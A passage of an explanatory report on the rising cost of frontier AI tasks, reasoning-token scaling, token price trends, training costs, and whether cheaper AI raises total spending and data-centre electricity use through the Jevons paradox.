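The number b measures how fast scores rose overall, and c measures how fast they rose among models that cost the same to run. On GPQA Diamond, b was 1.30 a year and c was 0.68. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate but only to 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress therefore came with higher running costs.

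The same comparison gives much smaller shares for the other benchmarks, about 15% for the AIME mathematics test and 19% for the SWE-bench Verified software test. Comparing only the record-holders with the cost-adjusted trend gives a smaller effect on every benchmark. Record-holders improved 48% faster than that trend on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that about a third of their progress came from spending. They improved only 14% faster on AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified.

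These are associations, and newer models differ from older ones in more than cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and software benefited from extra training on problems with checkable answers, and such training doesn't directly make each answer more expensive. On AIME, a model with a $0.10 budget matched the score one with a $1.00 budget had reached about three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, scores under a fixed budget levelled off.

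### Why a task takes more computation

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates that over seven years models grew 4,000-fold in parameters and the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together, that is a 400-million-fold increase, or about 17-fold a year.

Costs rose by much less, partly because of mixture-of-experts designs and more efficient ways of serving models. But chips give perhaps 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, which could offset only a small part of a 17-fold increase.

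Reasoning accounts for much of the growth in tokens. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord examined OpenAI's published scores for o1, its first reasoning model. The new training improved the model even at the same answer length, but most of the gain came from letting it write about 30 times as much reasoning. On the AIME math exam, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and Ord found the same pattern in several other models and tests. In the middle of the scale, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 30 percentage points.

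Spending more on tokens for an older model eventually stops improving its results, but newer models can benefit from more tokens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest useful token budget has grown over time. It also finds that larger models gain more from each extra token on long, difficult tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones.

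Agents raise the cost further because they call a model many times. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle part of the job. If 100 subagents each write 50,000 tokens, their output alone costs $200 at the model's price of $40 per million tokens.

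Developers also try to reduce token use. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Even when a given task takes fewer tokens, the average per task can rise, because customers use each new model for work that the previous one could not do.

### What a task has cost since 2024

In the best-known example of an expensive answer, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in December 2024 to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of small visual puzzles. A year later, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model on the harder ARC-AGI-2, scoring 37.6% at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The tests differ, so these figures don't measure a trend, but they show that a record score can become much cheaper when a new model replaces brute-force computation with better training.

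The cost of setting a record score rose again with ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. In July 2026, the highest score ARC Prize listed was 30%. That September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% for a total of $26,098 when it could carry forward only its own notes. With OpenAI's system for preserving its reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817.

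ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or at most about $18 a game. At that rate, $18,817 would pay people to complete more than 1,000 games, far more than the test contains. ARC Prize notes that most of the fee pays for testers' time, not the energy their brains use, which would cost less than a cent a session.

More reasoning didn't always make Astra more expensive to run. With notes only, the run without reasoning cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum reasoning. It scored 35.2%, compared with 62.7% at maximum reasoning. The run without reasoning probably cost more because a model that understands a game makes fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model.

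Failed attempts can make up most of the cost of running AI on unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Of the first five models, only Astra solved any. It solved two, for $218 and $247, but its whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved.

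Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and it solved three more problems. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per problem solved. Costs varied even on the same problem. Astra solved one in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time. Lean also adds work, since a proof may rely on results that nobody has yet written in that language. An 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

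Companies usually publish the cost of their successes. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find its solutions at roughly $2,000. The wording could mean all ten together, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each one. He noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it spent that much on without finding a solution. OpenAI also calculated the cost at the rates for Sol, a cheaper model, although an early version of Astra did the work. When both models went on sale as GPT-6, Astra cost five times as much per token as Sol.

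### Prices at the top and bottom of the market

The cost of a task also depends on the price per token, which has changed differently for cheap and expensive models. Du (2026) fitted trends to 62 prices of well-known models between 2020 and 2026 in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, an economic study from Wuhan University.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for prices to halve | Variation explained by the trend |
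|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The trend in flagship prices explains almost none of their variation, so Du concludes that they don't decline steadily. A new reasoning model can enter at a high price, and rivals then push the price down until the next one arrives. Reasoning models cost an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models over four quarters, but the ratio was 83 in the third quarter of 2024 and 0.5 in the first quarter of 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared at $0.55 against $15 for o1.

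Du takes R1's low price as evidence that the premium came from market power, arguing that a company could not sell reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. This argument covers only the price of each token, not the larger number of tokens that a reasoning model writes.

Defining tiers by price is a problem for the estimates because it keeps the trend within a tier flat. A flagship model whose price drops below $5, for example, leaves the flagship tier. Du also applies the definition inconsistently. The mid-tier trend starts at about $61, far above the tier's $5 limit, and Du measures the mid-tier decline from GPT-4 despite listing it as a flagship.

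Prices since the study ended are a better test. Those for the earlier models come from Du's records, and those for the newest models come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*.

| Date | OpenAI model | Input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | o1 | $15 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 |
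| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |

Du found that these prices have no steady trend. The newest flagship costs more per token than GPT-4o did in 2024. Anthropic made the same cut as OpenAI in November 2026, from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output.

Prices for the cheapest models have fallen more slowly than Du's trend predicts. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 in July 2024, and a price that halved every 1.10 years would have reached about $0.04 by September 2026. OpenAI charged $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Luna is much more capable than GPT-4o mini, so buyers got most of the improvement as higher quality. The average price firms pay also depends on how they divide their work between models like Luna and models like Astra, which cost 100 times as much.

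The cost of running an agent can fall by more than the headline price. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of ordinary input by 20%, but it cut the price of reading cached tokens by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million. The 50-step agent in the earlier caching example reads about 2.45 million tokens from the cache and writes 100,000 new ones to it. Its input would cost about $3.70 with the older model and $1.98 with the newer one, or 46% less.

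### Paid once or paid at every use

Ord argues that the shift to reasoning has changed who pays for progress and when. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use, and Ord writes that these costs, unlike training costs, "can't be made up in volume".

The argument depends on how well *reinforcement learning* (RL) scales. In this stage of training, a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Raising RL computation 100-fold took the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL computation raised the score half as much as a tenfold increase in the length of the model's working, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in working would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation.

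Increasing RL added little to the total computation for training while RL was a small part of it. If RL rises from 1% to 10% of the computation used for the first stage of training, the total grows by only about 9%. But in July 2025 the AI company xAI indicated that it had used as much computation on RL for its Grok 4 model as on the first stage. Raising RL another tenfold from there would take the total from twice the computation of the first stage to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord concludes that developers will have to get further gains mainly by letting models work longer, and that this gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

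Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of each use is real but may not last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a pace of roughly fivefold a year. Denain estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

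Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can make the RL line steeper. In one experiment Denain cites, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method improved scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in computation.

Denain concedes that costs could fall more slowly. Models may need some minimum size to work well as agents, and distilled models tend to be brittle. Distilled models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark-based estimates would overstate how fast costs are falling.

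Much of the disagreement between Ord and Denain arises because they measure different things. Ord compares the costs of leading models when they are new, while Denain tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability afterwards. Epoch AI's later price data support Denain, since the cost of a newly reached score falls by about two thirds in the first quarter. But the data don't show that the next leading model will be affordable, which is Ord's concern.

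The best test of that is whether AI work at the frontier is getting more expensive compared with human work. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. At its lowest, this rate ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

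Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and warns that METR may have overestimated the costs of OpenAI's models by using o1's prices. Another problem is that the method divides the spending limit for every task by the length of a typical one, but the limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model completes. A model might need a $10 limit to complete some four-hour tasks but spend about $1 on most tasks of one or two hours.

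A 2026 reanalysis of METR's records measured the cost of running models on tasks they completed. For tasks near their time horizons, recent leading models cost about 3% of what a person would have, and that share had not risen as models improved. With spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months, barely slower than without the limit. Successful attempts may cost less than failed ones, so 3% is probably too low as an average for all work. Counting failures raised the share for some reasoning models, but it still showed no upward trend.

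Longer tasks explain part of the rise in the cost of running the best AI systems. At 3% of $120 an hour, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and an eight-hour task costs $28.80. The most demanding task now costs eight times as much, but the price of an hour's work has not changed. Longer tasks can't explain the rising cost of answering GPQA Diamond questions, which stayed the same length. Buyers of the best model paid more for extra correct answers on that test.

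Neither side can settle whether reinforcement learning has reached its limit. Models improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026, but developers don't publish how much computation they spend on each stage of training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more training and how much from better methods.

### Training costs

Training the best models is getting more expensive as well. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the computation used has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At these rates, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training computation each year as the year before, which is close to the estimates for chips alone.

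*The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, finds slower growth, using Epoch AI's own database to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. After inflation, the record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. At 3.5-fold a year, it would have risen about 65-fold. Both rates are uncertain because GPT-4 may have been unusually expensive for its time and developers have published less about their recent models.

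Customers pay only part of the increase directly. Du compared 18 models and found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price per token, so a model that cost ten times as much to train would cost about 2.7 times as much per token. The link is statistically weak, but one would expect it if companies spread training costs over more customers.

More training can also reduce the cost of inference. MIRI reports that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs roughly 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on training and then 1 cent per answer, or $10 million on training and then 25 cents per answer. The first option becomes cheaper overall after 375 million answers, less than a day's use for a popular model. For an unsolved mathematics problem that needs only one correct answer, running the less-trained model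 for longer is cheaper.

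## Spending and electricity use as AI gets cheaper

Cheaper AI will lower the world's total spending on AI only if people don't respond by using much more of it. Economists call the extra use that greater efficiency causes the *rebound effect*, and they measure it as a share of the expected saving. Suppose a driver covers 12,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon and burns 480 gallons. A car with twice the mileage would burn 240 gallons over the same distance. If the owner drives 14,400 miles because driving is cheaper, the new car burns 288 gallons, so 48 of the expected 240 gallons of savings are lost, a rebound of 20%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

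The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal. He feared the country would run out, and wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think greater efficiency would make the coal last longer. *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, an essay on the history of energy efficiency, explains the mechanism with two steam engines. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 wasted about 99.3% of the energy in its coal, so it was worth running only beside a mine. James Watt's engine of 1769 wasted 96%, so it did nearly six times as much work with each ton. Factories far from any mine could then afford steam power, and Britain's coal output kept growing until 1913.

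Investors argued over the same point in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its cheap model. Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* reports that energy stocks lost more than $40 billion in a day, because a model that needed less computing seemed likely to need less power. Morgan Stanley's analysts replied that they saw several signs of the Jevons paradox in AI.

### When a lower price raises spending

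The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Economists often write it as a negative number, as Hausman did for mobile phones, but the sign is left out here. If the elasticity ε (epsilon) stays constant:

use = constant × price^(−ε)

spending = price × use = constant × price^(1−ε)

Spending rises after a price cut if ε is above one and falls if it is below one. The table gives the effect of halving the price.

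| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 29% less |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.6 | 3 times as much | 50% more |

Electricity use follows the same rule when better software halves the computing needed for each answer, because each answer then takes half the chip time and half the electricity. If the number of answers triples, total electricity use rises by half.

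An improvement that saves only electricity, such as better cooling, has a much smaller rebound. A reader commenting on Masley's *Jevons’ Paradox*, an essay about AI and the climate, noted that electricity is only about 10% of the cost of computing. Halving the electricity needed would therefore lower the cost by about 5%. Even with an elasticity of 4, computing use would rise only 23%, and total electricity use would still fall by nearly 40%.

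### Lighting, driving and Bitcoin

Artificial light is the standard example of a large rebound. The economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that by 2000 light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and that the country used 25,000 times as much of it. Total spending on light therefore rose at most about eightfold. The British economy grew much more, with income per person up fifteenfold and the population up almost fourfold, so light's share of national income fell to about a seventh of what it had been. Some of the extra use came from higher incomes, since richer people would have bought more light even if the price had not fallen.

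Driving has a much smaller rebound. Using data from 1966 to 2001, Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender estimated that Americans' extra driving offset about 22% of the fuel savings from better mileage over the long run. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, it offset only about 11%. Fuel is just one cost of a trip, and richer drivers care more about how long it takes.

*A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* argues that efficiency gains nearly always lead to greater energy use. American machines turned about 4% of the energy they consumed into useful work in 1900 and nearly 12% in 2000, while energy use per person tripled. In the essay's most extreme example, the chips that mine Bitcoin have become about a million times more efficient since 2010, and the network's electricity use has grown about a millionfold.

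But two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and Americans also became much richer during the twentieth century. Bitcoin is a special case because the network makes its puzzles harder whenever miners add computing power, so better chips don't produce more coins. Miners compete for a fixed number of new coins and keep adding machines until the electricity costs about as much as the coins are worth, so their power use depends mainly on the price of Bitcoin, which has risen from a few cents to tens of thousands of dollars.

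AI is more like steam power in the 1770s than like lighting or driving today. Its price is falling quickly, and many possible uses are still too expensive or unreliable to be worth paying for.

### What buyers paid in 2026

In June 2026 Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described AI as "Jevons paradox in action". *Fortune* (2026) supported the claim by reporting that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The second figure was a misreading of the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, published by the data company Silicon Data. The index tracks the average price buyers pay for a million tokens, weighted by how much they use each model, not total spending. The average price had doubled, most likely because buyers had moved to stronger models.

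Slok was right that spending had risen, though. Ramp manages corporate spending and can see what its American customers pay. Its *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that the average business spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as a year earlier. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

The average price then fell steeply. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that Silicon Data's index peaked at $2.07 in late May and had fallen 54%, to about 95 cents, by late October. It fell from 79 to 65 cents in a single week in November. The index had roughly doubled before May, so it has fallen only a little over a third since its launch in December 2025.

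Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic peaked at $1.22 in late February and had fallen 48% by late October. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), published in September, had put the peak at $1.15 in March. Ramp revises other figures when transactions arrive late, which may explain the difference.

Three things pushed the averages down:

- **Price cuts.** OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after its launch, and Anthropic announced cuts in August, as Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports.
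- **Cheaper models.** Some companies changed their default settings to steer employees away from the best models. In Ramp's data, the best models' share of tokens dropped from 53% in early August to 45% in September.
- **Caching.** Customers ran more long agent sessions, in which most of the text is cached and therefore cheap.

Caching can greatly lower the average price per token even if no provider changes its prices. Suppose new tokens cost $2 per million and cached ones cost 20 cents. If half of a customer's tokens come from the cache, the average is $1.10 per million. If the customer switches to long agent sessions and the cached share rises to 90%, the average falls to 38 cents. Neither price has fallen, and the customer's total bill may be larger. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors that she would love to "get us away from token-counting" and charge businesses for completed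 work.

Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, also credits a shift to open-weight models. That shift can't explain the fall in Ramp's index, because the index counts only OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp also found that just 3.6% of businesses on its platform used services that offer open-weight models.

### Rising use and flat spending

In August and September, businesses on Ramp's platform used more tokens without spending more. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that this had never happened before. Spending then rose 1.65% in October, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, while the average price per token fell 21% over roughly the same month. Token use must therefore have grown by nearly 30%. That implies a price elasticity of about one, at which a price cut leaves spending unchanged.

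A few months is a short time to judge demand. Engineers take holidays in August, and companies need time to find uses for cheaper models. Spending in the data is also very concentrated, with 1% of businesses providing about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on the platform. The median company in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median company overall.

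New uses could raise spending again, as they did for coal. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but customer service's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian warns that customer service suits fast, cheap models, so even rapid growth there may bring in less money than software engineering did.

Venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, used Ramp's data to estimate a much higher elasticity of 4.3. He reports that the price fell 43%, token use rose 11.1-fold and spending rose 4.7-fold. These figures are inconsistent, because 11.1 times the tokens at 57% of the price comes to 6.3 times the spending. If his token and spending figures are right, the price fell 58%, and the same method gives an elasticity of 2.8.

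His longer comparison, from January 2025 to November 2026, has the same problem. Token use rose 84.8-fold and spending 28.8-fold, which implies that the price per token fell 66%, but he reports a 54% fall. The price series may cover different purchases or average them differently.

Even an elasticity of 2.8 is too high, because the method attributes all the growth in use to lower prices. Businesses also bought more tokens because models got better at writing software. The period between 1 August and early September provides a rough test. The average price businesses paid fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. With an elasticity of 2.8, a 22% cut alone would have raised spending by 56%, but spending stayed flat.

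Tunguz's best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's revenue, which grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and was higher still in the third quarter alone. Nearly half of that revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces, which Ramp's data miss, so large customers may have kept increasing their spending while the companies in Ramp's data held back. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic's quarterly growth jumped from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 made tasks cheaper in November 2025. But Opus 4.5 was better as well as cheaper, so we can't tell how much of the jump came from price and how much from quality.

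### Investment and Battelle's forecast

The companies that build data centres plan to spend much more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year rose from over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Goldman Sachs, which probably counts more companies, expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027.

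That is an increase of 37.5% in a year. For AI revenue to keep pace while the average token price halved, customers would have to use 2.75 times as many tokens. If lower prices were the only reason for the extra use, the elasticity would have to be about 1.5, well above what Ramp's autumn data suggest. Lenders are also at risk. According to Roytburg, Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable if token prices don't hold up. Smaller cloud companies sold these bonds to build data centres before they had tenants.

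Battelle predicted in January that the cost of delivering AI would "come down significantly in 2026". The figures so far show he was right that the price of a given level of performance would keep falling and that developers would find ways to do the same work with less computing.

He was wrong about the cost of the computing itself. Tunguz reports that specialised cloud companies charged 48% more to rent AI chips in November than a year earlier, and memory chips more than doubled in price.

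Battelle's headline claim was that AI "can't cost this much", but planned investment rose by at least $80 billion in the year he expected falling costs to make such sums unnecessary. He also doubted that OpenAI would ever spend its $1.4 trillion, and it is too early to tell because the commitments run for years. His mistake was to treat demand as fixed. The cloud companies expect efficiency to improve, but they are betting that use will grow faster.

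### Data centres since 2010

According to Shim's figures, efficiency almost kept up with the demand for computing between 2010 and 2018. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres used about 205 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2018. They also estimated that the amount of computing data centres did had grown about 26% a year since 2010, while the amount they did per unit of electricity had grown about 25% a year.

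Much of that gain came from changes that a company can make only once. Firms closed small, badly cooled server rooms and moved their work to large cloud data centres. They also ran many programs on each server instead of leaving most of its capacity idle. Fewer inefficient server rooms remained each year, so these savings were shrinking when AI arrived.

American data centres used 58 TWh of electricity in 2014, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's total, according to a 2024 report by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The report attributed much of the increase to servers with AI chips, and projected that data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028.

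AI chips are becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. At those rates, the power that AI chips need nearly doubles every year (2.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.9).

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, it projects 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That is growth of nearly 16% a year. If AI's power use doubled every year, it would grow more than thirtyfold by 2030, so the projection assumes a sharp slowdown. The IEA expects delayed grid connections and equipment shortages to slow growth.

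An operator that can get only 100 megawatts from the grid, and has customers waiting, will use all 100 however efficient its chips are. More efficient chips let it sell more answers with the same power. Axios reported that Chevron and GE Vernova announced plans in January 2025 for gas plants beside data centres, which would use all the electricity the plants generated.

### Energy per prompt

In August 2025, Google published the most detailed account of what one AI answer uses. It estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as nine seconds of television. The estimate included cooling and idle machines, which simpler calculations often omit. The median prompt had used 33 times as much a year earlier, and most of the improvement came from better models and software. OpenAI's Sam Altman had given a similar figure, 0.34 watt-hours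 for an average ChatGPT query, but did not explain how he arrived at it.

Over the same period Google's electricity use rose, with its data centres using 27% more in 2024 than in 2023. Its "ambitions-based" emissions, the part of its carbon footprint that its climate targets cover, had grown 11% in a year and 51% since 2019, according to a news article that Masley quotes.

A company's total electricity use can rise while its energy per prompt falls, because the total is the energy per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts, plus everything else the company runs. Google said in May 2025 that its products were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up about 50-fold from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. If the energy per token had fallen 33-fold, as the energy for the median prompt did, the electricity used to process those tokens would still have risen by about half. This is only a rough guide,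 because tokens and prompts are different units.

Some prompts also use far more energy than the median, which would stay the same even if the longest tasks became a hundred times longer. Google's estimate covers only text prompts, not image or video generation or the training of models. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours would come to about 0.09 TWh a year, or less than 0.02% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Ordinary chat questions therefore explain very little of the growth in electricity use. Forecasters need to look much more closely at training, AI agents and the AI features that companies add to existing products.

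Google's case also differs from the usual rebound, in which lower prices lead customers to use more. Most people pay nothing for a Gemini prompt, so a more efficient model doesn't lower their price. The rebound comes from Google's own use of the model. When an answer costs Google a thirtieth as much, it can afford to put AI answers above millions of search results, even though nobody would have paid for those answers separately.

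### Whether the rebound is a problem

Some critics conclude from the rebound that efficiency makes matters worse. One blogger whom Masley quotes argues that people should worry more as the energy per prompt falls, because a company can reduce it only by building more data centres. But according to Google, most of its saving came from better software, without any new building. The University of Oxford's *DeepSeek claims to have cured AI's environmental headache* (2025) argues more cautiously that efficient AI is likely to use more energy in the long run. It cites a researcher's prediction that AI data centres will take over 20% of American electricity by 2030. The Berkeley laboratory's highest projection for all data centres was about 12% in 2028.

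Masley cites a 2021 review of historical evidence on the whole economy by Paul Brockway and colleagues, in which the median estimate was that rebound cancels 50 to 60% of the energy that efficiency should save. At a rebound of 55%, an improvement that engineers expected to save 100 TWh would save 45 TWh. In a few of the studies, rebound cancelled all of the savings. AI could well be one of these exceptions, because it is new and its users still want much more of it than they have.

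Masley mainly argues that a rebound can be good for the climate. As solar panels became cheaper, people bought far more of them, and the factories that make them now emit far more carbon than they did in 1980. The panels still reduce emissions overall, because each one prevents many times the emissions from making it. Masley thinks AI may work the same way. The IEA estimated in 2025 that existing AI applications, if widely adopted by industries, could cut energy-related carbon emissions by about 5% in 2035. It expected data centre emissions to peak at around 320 million tonnes in 2030, which Masley puts at about 1.3% of the world total if countries follow the agency's path to net zero.

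The 5% depends on wide adoption, which the IEA doesn't predict, and the agency warned that self-driving cars might lead people to travel more. A reader raised a more basic objection to Masley's comparison. Most of the new electricity demand comes from generative AI, which writes text and makes images, while most of the promised savings come from other uses of machine learning, such as controlling the heating in office buildings or balancing a power grid. Unlike a solar panel, which replaces fossil fuel whenever the sun shines on it, a chatbot saves energy only if somebody uses its answer to do something with less of it.
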